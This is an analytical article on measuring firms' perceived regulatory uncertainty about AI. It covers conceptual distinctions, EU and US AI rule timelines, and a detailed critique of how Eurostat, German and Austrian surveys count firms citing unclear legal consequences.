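# Measuring Perceived Regulatory Uncertainty about AI: Surveys, Newspaper Indices and Company Text

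## What perceived regulatory uncertainty is and why it is measured

Perceived regulatory uncertainty is how unsure an organisation says or shows it is about which rules will apply to it, when they will apply, how officials and courts will interpret them, and how authorities will enforce them. Because it is a perception, it can differ widely between firms subject to the same law. *The Interrelationship of Regulatory Uncertainty and Coalition Formation Within Marketing Channels* (McNeeley, 1995) cites a 1974 study in which some managers described their industry as unchanging while others, at the same level of the same industry, saw constant change.

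Management scholars worked on the idea in the 1980s, tried it out on drug makers in the 1990s and later on firms facing climate policy. AI has given it a new subject. Since 2023 the United States and the European Union have adopted, revoked and postponed major AI rules, and many firms complain that they cannot tell what the law asks of them. Using 2025 data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, the AI Council at BCCI, in *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, reports that 53.61% of EU firms that had considered AI without adopting it gave unclear legal consequences as a reason. (BCCI is the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry.)

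People have long disagreed about how far to believe such complaints. *Myths and Realities of Regulatory Uncertainty* (Thomasson, 2010) called most talk of businesses paralysed by uncertain taxes and regulations "little more than politically-driven spin". *Fluctuations in Uncertainty* (Bloom, 2013) describes a similar dispute among economists after the 2008 crisis, in which the IMF and the OECD held that uncertainty had worsened the recession and the recovery, while Paul Krugman thought the argument a smoke screen for bad policy and weak demand. A firm that merely finds a law expensive has an obvious motive to call it unclear. The practical case for measurement is that a government deciding whether to clarify, delay or repeal a rule needs some way to tell whether firms find it unclear or just expensive.

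### What a firm can be unsure about

*Can National Innovation Substitute the Role of Environmental Regulation* (Ortiz-de-Mandojana, Aguilera-Caracuel and colleagues, 2011) uses a common definition of perceived regulatory uncertainty: "an individual's perceived inability to predict the future state of the regulatory environment". This is too narrow for AI, since firms are often unsure about existing rules too. McNeeley's list of causes is wider. It includes new rules, changes to existing rules, changes in enforcement, and agencies whose powers overlap and whose rules conflict. It helps to split the concept into uncertainty about the content, timing, interpretation and enforcement of rules.

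Uncertainty about *content* is uncertainty about what the rules will require, or whether there will be any. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires developers of large AI models to disclose their safety protocols, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Less than three months later President Trump signed an order meant to curb state AI laws. Developers in California then could not be sure that SB 53 would last.

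The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sorts AI systems by risk, shows how the *timing* of rules can be uncertain. Its duties for many high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The regulation postponing them, the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026), a client note from the law firm Garrigues, describes this as "the very last minute". A company budgeting in April 2026 could know every duty in the Act but not whether it had four months or twenty to prepare.

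*Interpretation* is how authorities will read the text. The European Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft when the Omnibus came out, as the law firm Paul, Weiss points out in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026). So a firm could now know the text and date of the rules without knowing whether the rules covered its product.

The remaining uncertainty is about *enforcement*. It matters a good deal whether anyone will check compliance and what happens if they do. Since February 2025 the Act has required firms to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, a duty known as AI literacy. In July 2026 the AI Council at BCCI observed that the Act's fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of turnover do not cover this duty. The council also found that the Commission's guidance gives 3 August 2026 as the start of supervision where the Act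 gives 2 August, though one day hardly matters.

Uncertainty about when rules apply can change independently of uncertainty about what they mean. Publication of the Omnibus settled the timing but left the interpretation open. A questionnaire with a single box for "legal uncertainty" combines the two, and later analysis cannot separate them.

Firms also differ in how much they know about what they are unsure of. Marcus, Aragon-Correa and Pinkse (2011), in *Firms, Regulatory Uncertainty, and the Natural Environment*, describe four degrees: a manager can make a single best forecast, can put odds on several outcomes, can describe the outcomes without odds, or cannot even describe them. The main distinction comes from the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 called cases with known odds "risk" and the rest "uncertainty". Bloom uses "uncertainty" for both, and most instruments in this field do the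 same because a ticked survey box or a newspaper article doesn't show whether anyone had odds in mind.

### Milliken's three questions

*Three Types of Perceived Uncertainty About the Environment* (Milliken, 1987) divides perceived uncertainty by what the manager does not know. State uncertainty is not knowing what is happening or will happen in the firm's surroundings. Effect uncertainty is being unable to predict how those conditions will affect the firm, which can occur even when the manager has all the facts about them. Response uncertainty is not knowing what options the firm has or what would follow from choosing one of them.

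A company that sells triage software to hospitals has state uncertainty if it cannot tell whether the legislature will pass an AI bill. If the bill passes and the company cannot work out whether the law covers triage, it has effect uncertainty. If its lawyers conclude that the law does cover the product, the company may still not know whether to redesign the software, add human review or leave the market.

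Uncertainty about a rule's content or timing is mostly state uncertainty, while uncertainty about its interpretation is mostly effect uncertainty. Much response uncertainty is not about the law, so clearer statutes will not resolve it, though better advice might. A ministry that treats every report of legal uncertainty as a request for clearer rules will therefore sometimes clarify rules when that was not the problem.

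McNeeley tested the distinction among American drug manufacturers, using four questionnaire items each for state and effect uncertainty and three for response uncertainty. The survey went to chief executives at 281 companies, who were asked to pass copies to colleagues, and drew 228 usable replies from 85 companies. Legal and regulatory staff reported less state and effect uncertainty than general managers, marketers or production and research staff did, but the groups did not differ on response uncertainty. Within every group, people who were unsure in one way tended to be unsure in the others. The correlations, from 0.28 to 0.73, suggest a common source but are too weak to treat the three types as one. The study covers only one heavily regulated industry, and the chief executives chose who answered. Still, the results of AI surveys also depend on who answers, because a lawyer and a head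 of marketing at the same company may give different answers.

Ashill and Jobber (2009), in *Measuring State, Effect, and Response Uncertainty*, found that no one had fully and rigorously developed and tested scales for the three types of uncertainty in the 22 years since Milliken's article. They ran a two-phase study to develop and test them.

### What it is not

Regulatory burden is the cost of complying with rules whose content is known. It can be high when uncertainty is low. Marcus and colleagues summarise research finding that China's tightening environmental enforcement did not by itself keep firms out of the market, and write that firms "appreciate stringency so long as it eliminates uncertainty". Reducing the burden can also increase uncertainty. *EU Emissions Trading*, from the Wuppertal Institute, a German climate research institute, argues that weakening Europe's carbon market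 adds to the doubt about which rules will apply in future. The institute favours a strong carbon market, so it has an interest in this argument, but the same reasoning applies to AI. Postponing the high-risk duties reduced the burden on firms and may also have led them to believe that EU deadlines can move.

Researchers easily confuse regulatory uncertainty with regulatory burden. Ortiz-de-Mandojana and colleagues measured regulatory uncertainty in 19 countries with an existing indicator of environmental governance. The indicator includes the clarity and stability of regulations and the consistency of enforcement, which are relevant to uncertainty. It also includes the stringency of regulation, which is closer to burden, and a country's leadership in environmental policy, which is neither. Finland, Germany and Sweden ranked as the most certain countries, and India, Brazil and South Africa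 as the least. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in certainty, and some may only reflect that rich countries have more environmental law.

Disliking a regulation is also different from being uncertain about it, since a firm may know exactly what a rule requires and still resent it. Xie (2022), in *Comparing Regulatory Uncertainty with Other Policy Uncertainty Measures*, reports that earlier work with Tara Sinclair scored American newspapers for both sentiment and uncertainty about regulation. Sentiment seemed to matter more to the economy. This is a reason not to treat the word "uncertainty" as a neutral description when business leaders use it.

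Researchers who analyse company text use "exposure" to mean how much a firm talks about a topic, which is different from how uncertain the firm is about it. A bank with a large compliance department may discuss the AI Act in every annual report and be sure of its position, while a small software firm that has never mentioned the Act may have no idea whether it applies. *Strategizing in an Unpredictable Climate*, a study of how companies cope with unsettled regulation, uses the word slightly differently, to mean the likelihood that future rules will affect a firm. Exposure in this sense is also distinct from uncertainty. Firms that felt more uncertainty used a broader range of strategies, while firms that seemed more likely to be affected by future rules worked more actively to cope.

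Last, there is uncertainty about AI itself. The economist Juan Reyes built a monthly AI Uncertainty index from newspapers. Reyes's *Why uncertainty about artificial intelligence matters for the economy* describes the index as covering productivity, wages, jobs and skills, as well as government regulation. It rises when a powerful model comes out as well as when a government announces rules. A company that postpones an AI project because it expects a better model next spring is uncertain, but legislation can't resolve that uncertainty.

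### Level, spread and the decision to wait

Economists use "uncertainty" to mean how widely the possible outcomes differ, as distinct from how good or bad they are on average. Uncertainty can hold back investment even when the average stays the same, as a numerical example shows.

A firm can spend 100 on a project that returns 150 if the coming AI rules are light and 60 if they are strict, and it thinks each is equally likely. Each return is valued on the day the firm invests. The average return is 105, so investing today is worth 5. If the firm can instead wait a year, learn the rules, and invest only if they are light, it has an equal chance of gaining 50 or nothing. That averages 25, or about 23 in today's money at a 10% discount rate, which is more than four times the value of investing now.

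If the returns are instead 108 and 102, the average is still 105 and investing today is still worth 5. But the project now makes money under either set of rules, so by waiting a year the firm would learn nothing useful and only delay the gain.

| Return if rules are light / strict | Average return | Invest now | Wait a year, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 / 60 | 105 | 5 | 22.7 |
| 111 / 99 | 105 | 5 | 5 |
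| 108 / 102 | 105 | 5 | 4.5 |

The middle row is the tipping point. With any wider spread around the same average, the firm does better to wait.

A possible loss counts for more in this choice than an equal possible gain. If the firm waits, it loses only one year's discount on the gain it would make under light rules, but avoids the whole loss it would make under strict ones. At a 10% discount rate, one unit of possible loss weighs as much as eleven units of possible gain. If the firm would still get back only 60 under strict rules, investing today would be the better choice only if it would get back more than 540 under light rules. Bloom traces this asymmetry to a 1983 paper by Ben Bernanke, who called it the "bad news principle". Asking managers whether they feel hopeful about AI rules on balance will therefore reveal little about whether they are delaying investment, which depends on how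 bad they think the bad case is and how likely they think it is.

Certainty has no magic of its own, either. A firm that knew strict rules were coming would drop this project for good.

In an example from *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck 1990), a survey of the theory, a firm can build a widget factory for 800. Widgets sell for 100 today and from next year will sell permanently for either 150 or 50, with equal odds. Building now is worth 300 and waiting a year is worth 386, so the option to wait is worth 86. If the factory costs less than 642, the income lost by waiting outweighs the benefit, and the firm should build at once. Pindyck concludes that a government may encourage investment more through stability and credibility than through tax incentives.

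The theory predicts that uncertainty will delay investment if the firm cannot get its money back and is able to wait. Bloom gives examples where one of these conditions fails. Employers hire part-time staff in uncertain times because they can easily let them go. The founder of an online bookshop in the mid-1990s could not wait, because a rival would have taken the market. In AI, a firm that rents a chatbot by the month loses little if the rules turn strict, so the theory predicts little delay. A maker of medical devices that must redesign a product and have it certified has far more to lose. AI developers racing one another may feel just as uncertain but invest anyway. Bloom adds that uncertainty may even encourage research, since a firm can lose only what it has put into a failed project, while the potential gains from a successful one are unlimited.

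Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht (2009), in *Regulatory Uncertainty*, show that companies under flexible and very uncertain regulation do not necessarily postpone investment. Some invested to secure resources that would give them a competitive edge, and others to use assets they already had or to relieve pressure from outside institutions. A later section examines the evidence on whether uncertainty lowers investment overall.

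In practice, the level of people's expectations is hard to separate from their spread. Bloom used stock-market volatility to identify 17 jumps in uncertainty between 1962 and 2008, and all but one came with bad news. In German firm data, Lautenbacher (2021) found that more pessimistic managers were also more uncertain, and that this held within the same firm over time. A manager who reports uncertainty on a survey may therefore mostly mean that they expect things to get worse. One way around this problem is to ask for probabilities. Since 1992 the Philadelphia Federal Reserve has asked forecasters for the probability that GDP growth will fall in each of ten ranges, so each answer gives both an average and a spread. A survey could in principle ask managers for the probability that a given AI duty will apply to them by a given date.

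### AI rules that serve as test events

An instrument that tracks regulatory uncertainty should respond when the rules become harder or easier to predict. The table lists the events that later sections use to check this.

| Date | Event | What changed for firms |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Developers of the most powerful models must report safety tests to the US government; agencies start on standards and guidance |
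| 1 August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | A staggered timetable begins |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | The federal reporting duty ends; nothing replaces it yet |
| 2 February 2025 | First AI Act duties apply | Bans on certain practices; AI literacy duty |
| 1 July 2025 | US Senate drops a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | States remain free to legislate |
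| 2 August 2025 | AI Act duties for general-purpose models apply | Providers of large models come under the Act |
| 19 November 2025 | European Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus | High-risk deadlines may move |
| 11 December 2025 | President Trump signs an order against state AI laws | Doubt over which state laws will survive |
| 27 July 2026 | Digital Omnibus enters into force | High-risk duties move to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |

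Stanford HAI dates the end of Biden's order to 23 January 2025, when a follow-up order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI was issued, but an order cancelling many of Biden's directives had revoked it three days earlier. Two law firms' client notes cover the EU. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) confirms that the Act has entered into force, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the dates of the Omnibus from proposal to entry into force. The National Law Review (2026) rightly warns businesses not to treat the Omnibus as a general pause, because it also added prohibitions on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, dates these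 prohibitions to 2 December 2026.

Congress has not settled the American dispute. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes three major proposals on the most capable AI models in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026): the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws.

Official dates are often a poor guide to when uncertainty changed. It was public by July 2024 that the first AI Act duties would apply on 2 February 2025, so when they took effect, the burden on firms rose but firms had little left to learn. Similarly, the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order months before the repeal. The Omnibus is a better test because, for the eight months between its proposal and its publication, firms had one timetable in law and another that might replace it. A measure of uncertainty should rise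 during that period and fall afterwards. A measure that jumps equally on every date in the table is more likely to reflect attention rather than uncertainty.

### Three tests for the instruments

An instrument has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. A useful check for a measure of regulatory uncertainty is how it responds when a rule becomes stricter and clearer at the same time. The measure should fall. If it rises, it probably reflects the burden of the rule or dislike of it.

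Different measures of the same thing agree when they move together. Xie compared four American measures built from text. The newspaper index of regulatory uncertainty had a correlation of only 0.34 with the Economic Policy Uncertainty index, the best-known newspaper measure, while a measure of political risk from company earnings calls had a correlation of 0.82 with it. High agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears, because two measures can share a flaw.

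A measure passes the prediction test if it reliably moves before firms change their behavior and seldom moves otherwise. In Xie's comparison, which used data up to 2019, a jump in the regulatory uncertainty index had no statistically significant effect on later output or employment, while jumps in the other three measures preceded large drops in both. Failure on this test is harder to interpret than failure on the others, because a firm racing its competitors may be very unsure about the rules and still invest.

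## The EU's official survey question on legal clarity

The figure of 53.61% for unclear legal consequences comes from one answer option in an annual survey of how firms use information and communication technology (ICT). The member states' statistical offices run the survey, and Eurostat combines their results. The survey has included questions about AI every year since 2021 except 2022. Firms that have considered AI but do not use it pick their reasons from a list that includes "lack of clarity about the legal consequences". In 2025, only about one in nine EU firms were asked for their reasons.

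### How a firm reaches the box

Ireland's form, the Central Statistics Office's *Survey on ICT Usage and E-commerce in Enterprises 2026* (2026), starts with the firm's main activity, internet access and number of staff. A firm without internet access skips almost everything else, including the AI questions. The others answer questions on online sales, ICT staff, data analysis and cloud computing before reaching a definition of AI and a list of eight technologies: tools that analyse written text; recognise speech; generate text, speech or code; generate images, video or sound; recognise people or objects in images; learn from data; automate workflows or support decisions; and steer machines such as drones. The firm ticks every technology it uses, or "None of the above".

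*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1310* (2025) sets which questions can follow the list of eight AI technologies in the 2026 survey. A firm that ticks at least one technology counts as an AI user. It is asked how it acquired the software and, in some countries, what it uses the software for, but not why firms might avoid AI. A firm that ticks none may be asked whether it has considered using any of the technologies. If it hasn't, the AI questions end there. Otherwise, it can tick any of eight reasons for not using AI: cost, missing expertise, incompatible equipment or software, poor or unavailable data, worries about breaching data protection, unclear legal consequences, ethical objections, and AI being of no use to the firm. The Commission's wording of the legal item gives one example, liability for damage that AI causes.

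The list of technologies is mandatory for member states in 2026, but the filter question and all eight reasons are optional, and Ireland leaves them out. An Irish firm that ticks "None of the above" goes straight to the questions on ICT security, so a company that dropped an AI project on its lawyers' advice cannot report that.

### Who answers, and who is left out

Eurostat (2025) reports that in 2025 the national offices surveyed 157,000 of the EU's 1.53 million firms with at least ten employees and self-employed persons, about one in ten. The offices generally draw random samples within each industry and size class and collect the answers through web questionnaires. Eurostat gives no response rate for the EU as a whole, and refers readers to the quality reports that each national office files every year.

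EU law obliges member states to carry out the survey and deliver the data, while national law decides whether a firm has to reply. In Ireland the survey is statutory, so firms must. An official survey of this kind escapes one weakness of most polls, in which the firms with the strongest grievances are the likeliest to take part. (A later section deals with response biases in general.)

The survey does not cover all EU enterprises. Including firms with fewer than ten people is optional, so many AI start-ups are left out. The survey also excludes farming, mining, public administration, education and health care, and it excludes finance unless a country chooses to add it. The AI Act treats credit assessment and education as high-risk uses of AI, so some of the organisations with the most reason to study the Act are not in the sample.

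Eurostat generally weights the answers by number of firms rather than by staff or turnover, so a small firm counts as much as a large one. Since 83% of the firms in scope have between 10 and 49 people, the totals mostly describe small companies.

### The series so far

Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024) reports that in 2021, 8% of firms used at least one of the seven AI technologies then on the list. It covers the types, purposes and sources of their AI, but not why other firms didn't use it. The figures have a gap in 2022. For the next two years, Ionașcu's *Artificial Intelligence Adoption in the European Union* (2025) reports the share of all firms that cited legal doubt as a reason for not using AI, which was 3% in 2023 and 5% in 2024. The AI Council at BCCI instead gives the share among firms that had considered AI, which was 52.52% in 2024 and 53.61% in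 2025.

The two sets of numbers are consistent. In 2024, 4.89% of all firms cited worries about data protection in Ionașcu's figures, compared with 48.83% of firms that had considered AI without using it in the council's. Dividing the first percentage by the second shows that 10.0% of all firms had considered AI without using it, and the figures for missing expertise give the same result. About 5.3% of all firms therefore cited legal doubt in 2024.

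| EU firms with 10 or more people | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI, % of all firms | 8 | 13 | 20 |
| Considered AI but do not use it, % of all firms | – | 10.0 | 11.1 |
| Cite legal doubt, % of firms that considered AI | – | 52.52 | 53.61 |
| Cite legal doubt, % of all firms | 3.0 | 5.3 | 6.0 |

Legal doubt appears to double in two years in the bottom row, but most of that growth probably has little to do with the law. Between 2023 and 2024 the share of all firms citing legal doubt grew by about 75%, while the share citing data protection grew by 78% and the share citing missing expertise by 60%. When every reason on the list grows this fast at once, the most likely explanation is that more firms reached the question. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, and by 2024 many more managers had thought about AI.

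Comparing one reason with another avoids the problem of the base, which cancels out. For every 100 firms that cited missing expertise, 67 cited legal doubt in 2023, 74 in 2024 and 76 in 2025. Most of that increase came between the 2023 and 2024 waves, and the EU was adopting the AI Act while the 2024 survey was under way. This timing is weak evidence that the Act caused the increase, because legal doubt fell relative to concern about data protection. For every 100 firms worried about data protection, 109 cited legal doubt in 2023, 108 in 2024 and 102 in 2025.

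The rise of 1.09 points between 2024 and 2025 is also too small to interpret. The offices surveyed 157,000 firms in each year, and 10 or 11% of firms had considered AI, so perhaps 16,000 firms a year saw the list. If these were simple random samples, chance alone would produce a difference of up to about 1.1 points 95% of the time. The real margin is wider, since some firms did not reply and some countries did not ask the question.

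Among Bulgarian companies that had considered AI, the share citing legal doubt fell from 53.51% to 50.29% over the same year, while the share citing a lack of expertise rose from 61.60% to 72.69%. Bulgarian companies are very unlikely to have lost that much expertise in that time. Fewer than 5% of them had considered AI, and percentages for such a small group can change sharply.

The AI Council at BCCI points out that Eurostat's overview article, with data extracted in December 2025, still shows the 2024 values for the reasons, so readers who look these numbers up should check the year.

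Results for 2026 have begun to appear. Germany's statistical office, Destatis, reports in *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class* that 37% of German firms use AI, up from 26% the year before. The share is 33% among small firms, 49% among medium-sized ones and 73% among large ones. These figures don't cover firms' reasons for using or not using AI. Member states had until 5 October to send Eurostat their 2026 data, and Eurostat aims to publish in December.

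The 2026 wave matters more than the earlier ones for judging the legal item. Fieldwork usually takes place in the first half of the year, which in 2026 fell between the Commission's proposal of the Digital Omnibus and its publication. If the item tracks uncertainty about the timing of rules, it should rise in 2026 and fall in 2027. But because the questions about reasons are optional, the countries behind the EU figure may change from year to year. Eurostat publishes an EU total once it has data from 55% of the countries concerned, representing 60% of the population, without estimating the rest, so 15 of the 27 members could be enough.

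Data for some countries were already missing in 2025. Statistik Austria's *Nutzung von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2026), a report by Austria's statistical office, lists no data for Czechia, Estonia, France, Ireland and Romania on whether firms had considered AI. The "EU" figure of 53.61% therefore appears to exclude French firms.

### One answer, three bases

The base of a percentage is the group of which it is a share, and Eurostat's dataset, which has the code isoc_eb_ai, offers several for the same tick. The AI Council at BCCI gives the size of the group that considered AI as 11.1% of all firms, and the share using AI as 19.95%. The rest is arithmetic:

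- Of firms that considered AI and do not use it, 53.61% cite legal doubt.
- Of all firms, 0.5361 × 11.1% = 5.95% do.
- Of firms that do not use AI, 5.95 ÷ 80.05 = 7.4% do.

In a typical group of 1,000 firms, 200 use AI and 689 neither use it nor have considered it. The remaining 111 have considered it but don't use it, and 60 of these select the survey option about legal clarity.

Statistik Austria (2026) reports an EU figure of 8% of firms that do not use AI in a June 2026 press release. The calculation above gives 7.4%, which rounds to 7%. Rounding in the 11.1% cannot explain the difference, because it allows a value of at most 7.47%. A data revision may explain it, since the Austrian office used the 26 February 2026 version of Eurostat's database and the Bulgarian council used the 15 June version.

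A more likely cause is the definition of a non-user. Only firms with internet access get the AI questions. If Eurostat counts only firms that answered those questions, non-users make up slightly less than the 80.05% left after subtracting users from all firms. Only 0.7% of EU firms would need to be offline for the result to reach 7.5%, which rounds to 8. Bulgaria's figures have a similar discrepancy. The shares of all firms imply that 5.3% of Bulgarian non-users had considered AI, but Statistik Austria's chart shows 6%. If 2.5% of Bulgarian firms were offline, that would account for the difference. The five missing countries may add to the EU gap, because French, Czech and Romanian firms use AI less than the average, but they cannot explain the Bulgarian one. The EU figure is probably very close to 7.5%.

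The choice of base can reverse a comparison between countries.

| 2025 | Legal doubt, % of firms that considered AI | % of firms not using AI | % of all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 53.6 | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Austria | 48 | 10.8 | 7.6 |
| Bulgaria | 50.3 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

Legal doubt is more common in Austria than in the EU as a whole when measured as a share of all firms, but less common as a share of firms that have considered AI. This is because Austrian non-users are much more likely to have considered AI (23%, against 14% in the EU). Bulgaria appears to have almost no legal doubt when measured against broader groups of firms, but is close to average among firms that have considered AI. The share of non-users that have considered AI ranges from 4% in Poland to 31% in Finland, so a map of legal doubt among all firms would largely show where managers have thought about AI.

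Firm size has a similar effect. Markeviciute (2026), in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, reports legal doubt among 7.51% of medium-sized firms and 8.12% of large ones, and concludes that large firms are slightly more concerned. The article does not state the base, but the figures only make sense as shares of all firms of each size. If 8.12% were a share of large non-users, only about 15% of those non-users could have considered AI, compared with 58% in Austria. Since 55% of large firms already use AI, the firms behind the 8.12% are all in the other 45%.

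| Firm size (people) | Use AI, % | Legal doubt, % of all firms of that size | Legal doubt, % of non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–49 | 17.0 | about 5.6 | about 7 |
| 50–249 | 30.4 | 7.5 | 11 |
| 250 or more | 55.0 | 8.1 | 18 |

The figure for small firms is the total minus the larger firms, and the last column is the middle column divided by the share of non-users. Among firms that do not use AI, large ones cite legal doubt more than twice as often as small ones. This may mean that large firms worry more about the law, or only that someone in a large firm has nearly always considered AI.

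Mistakes about which firms a percentage covers are common. A summary of Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) on the website of the Italian telecoms group TIM lists missing skills as a barrier for 70.3% of businesses, but that figure covers only the ninth of firms that saw the list. Markeviciute takes the low score for "not useful", about 2%, as a sign that most companies understand that AI might help them, but most non-users were never offered that answer. Statistik Austria's press release reports that 15% of firms that considered AI cited missing expertise, but its own table gives that number as a share of all non-users. Among Austrian firms that considered AI, the share is about 64%.

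### How the share can rise when no firm is less sure

The group of firms that sees the list changes from year to year, so the share citing legal doubt can change even if no firm changes its opinion of the law. Suppose 20 firms have considered AI but do not use it, and 10 of them cite legal doubt. Over the next year, 8 of the 20 adopt AI, including 2 that had cited legal doubt. Of the 12 that remain, 8 still cite legal doubt, so the share has risen from 50% to 67%.

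The share can also fall while more firms are in doubt. Suppose 12 firms that had never thought about AI start to consider it, and 4 of them cite legal doubt. The list grows to 24 firms, of which 12 tick the legal box. The share falls back to 50%, although the number of firms in doubt has risen from 8 to 12.

| | Considered AI, do not use it | Cite legal doubt | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 10 | 50% |
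| After 8 adopt, 2 of them doubters | 12 | 8 | 67% |
| After 12 more consider AI, 4 of them doubters | 24 | 12 | 50% |

The real group is changing fast enough for this to matter. Between 2024 and 2025, AI users grew from about 130 to about 200 in every 1,000 EU firms, while firms that had considered AI but did not use it grew only from 100 to 111. The published totals fit two extremes. In one, 70 of the original 100 adopted AI and 81 others joined the group. In the other, none of the 100 left, and all the new users came from firms that had not considered AI a year earlier. In Germany, the 2025 group was about 15% of all firms, and AI use rose by 11 percentage points in the following year.

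If firms with fewer legal worries are more likely to adopt AI, growing adoption will raise the share by itself. The share could therefore have risen by about one percentage point, in a year when use went from 13% to 20%, even if firms had become more sure of the law.

The list of technologies also changed in 2025, when tools that generate images, video or sound became the eighth item. The AI Council at BCCI says that this affects only the figures for use, but it can also slightly change who is asked for reasons. A firm whose only AI is an image generator would have counted as a non-user in 2024 and may have been asked for its reasons, but in 2025 it counts as a user and is not asked. Without the new item, Austria's rate of use would have been 28.9% instead of 29.9%, according to Statistik Austria, so the effect is small. The change in the EU's legal item between the two years is also small.

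Following the same firms over time would settle much of this. Eurostat cannot do it, because national offices send it only totals and the firms in the sample rotate. The national offices do hold the individual answers, and Statistik Austria lists the 2025 survey in its catalogue of data for researchers. Researchers could at least see which reasons firms tick together. They might also find enough firms that answered in two successive years to tell whether firms changed their answers or different firms answered.

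### For and against the filter

There are good reasons to ask only firms that have considered AI. Those firms at least have a decision to explain when they tick legal doubt. The owner of a small building firm who has never thought about AI has no informed view of AI liability, and would probably tick whichever of the eight listed reasons sounded sensible. The result would be a large percentage that meant very little. Questions also take up firms' time. When 19 countries asked about this in 2010, the whole survey took 40 minutes on average, and Eurostat has to keep the burden below a fixed limit.

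On the other hand, legal doubt may keep some firms from considering AI in the first place. A clinic-software company that hears from its trade association that AI law is full of risks may never discuss using AI. It will truthfully answer that it has not considered AI and will be left out of the count, although the item is meant for firms like it. There is no figure for how common this is, but the filter removes 86% of non-users because they have not considered AI. If one in ten of those firms had stayed away for legal reasons, counting them would more than double the number of firms held back by legal doubt.

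The regulation also does not define "considered", so one respondent might count a chat over lunch and another only a costed proposal. Eurostat acknowledges small differences between countries in translation and routing, and it is hard to believe that Finnish non-users are really eight times as likely as Polish ones to have given AI any thought.

Dropping the filter would create other problems, so it makes sense to publish the filtered share together with the size of the group it describes. Surveys with similar wording filter differently or not at all, which is one reason their results differ so much from these.

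### What a tick leaves out

The item does not specify which law is unclear. Its only example, liability for damage, is mainly governed by national civil law and the EU's rules on defective products, not by the AI Act. Respondents could therefore tick the box because they are uncertain about the Act or about liability rules that neither the Act nor the Omnibus affects. Those uncertain about data protection law may tick the separate privacy item instead, or both.

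The item also does not record how strong the doubt is. Firms can tick several reasons, and Austrian firms that had considered AI ticked about three on average. Markeviciute writes that 10.51% of medium-sized firms list missing expertise as the "main reason", but the survey has no question about a firm's main reason. A company that gave up AI because it cost too much, and ticked the legal box as an afterthought, counts the same as one whose lawyers stopped a finished project. The item therefore cannot show how many of the 60 firms in every 1,000 would adopt AI if the law were clear.

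The question is also slow to reflect any improvement in legal clarity. According to the AI Council at BCCI, its base consists of firms that have *ever* considered AI. A firm that looked at image recognition in 2021, found the legal position unclear and never returned to the subject can still tick the box in 2025, even though its answer describes the law as it looked four years earlier.

The largest omission is the firms that use AI. They are a fifth of all firms and more than half of large ones, and most rules on using AI apply to them. They may be sure of their legal position, or they may have adopted AI despite serious doubts. Austria added its own questions for these firms in 2025. A third of Austrian AI users have an internal policy on AI, and 91% of those policies cover data protection or legal requirements. Of the users that train their staff in AI, 48% include the legal framework,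 and among large firms 72% do. Legal questions evidently continue after adoption, but an internal policy can reflect either confidence or worry. The Commission's optional questions for AI users already include one on whether they check their systems for bias, and a question on legal clarity could be added next to it.

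## Other surveys of companies and AI developers

Two German surveys produced almost the same percentage as the EU's question, which gave 53.61%. The Bundesnetzagentur's *KI in Unternehmen* (2025) found that 54% of firms named legal uncertainty as a limit on their use of AI, and Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) found 53%. The match is a coincidence, because each percentage describes a different group of firms. As shares of all firms, the results are about 26% for the Bundesnetzagentur, 53% for Bitkom and 6% for the EU.

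The Bundesnetzagentur (Federal Network Agency) regulates Germany's energy and telecoms networks and has been preparing to implement the AI Act there since April 2025. Its interviewers phoned firms of every size between October and December 2024 and completed 808 interviews from a list of 8,036 addresses. They put the question about limits only to firms that used AI, planned to use it or were considering it. These were roughly half of all firms, since 29% used AI and about 19% more planned to.

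Bitkom, the trade association of Germany's digital industry, phoned 604 firms with at least 20 staff in July and August 2025 and spoke to whoever was responsible for AI. It put its question to every firm in the sample, including the 17% for which AI was not a topic. Only about 15% of German firms were eligible for the EU's question that year, so at most about 15% of all German firms could have chosen its legal option. Most of the gap between 6% and 53% therefore comes from which firms were asked.

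### Doubt among firms that use AI

Unlike the EU survey, Bitkom's also covers the legal worries of firms that already use AI. Of the 215 AI users in its sample, 53% named legal hurdles or unclear points, the same share as among all firms. Only 34% of users named missing technical know-how as an obstacle, which implies about 64% among firms not using AI. Either firms learn the technology faster than the law, or skilled firms adopt AI whether or not they understand the law. A single survey cannot separate these explanations, but in both cases legal doubt continues after adoption. If AI users across the EU cited legal doubt as often as Bitkom's, including them would raise the share of all EU firms citing it in 2025 from 6% to about 17%.

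An Austrian survey offers a better comparison because it used the EU's phrase about legal consequences with both users and non-users of AI. The Austrian Economic Chamber commissioned it for its information and consulting section, which includes advertising agencies, IT firms, estate agents and insurance brokers. Gavac and Fürst (2026), in *Anwendung und Auswirkungen Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI) in Unternehmen 2026*, report answers from 4,261 establishments averaging fewer than five employees. Among those using or planning to use AI, 39% named a lack of clarity about legal consequences as a problem. Among those with no such plans, 17% gave it as a reason for not using AI.

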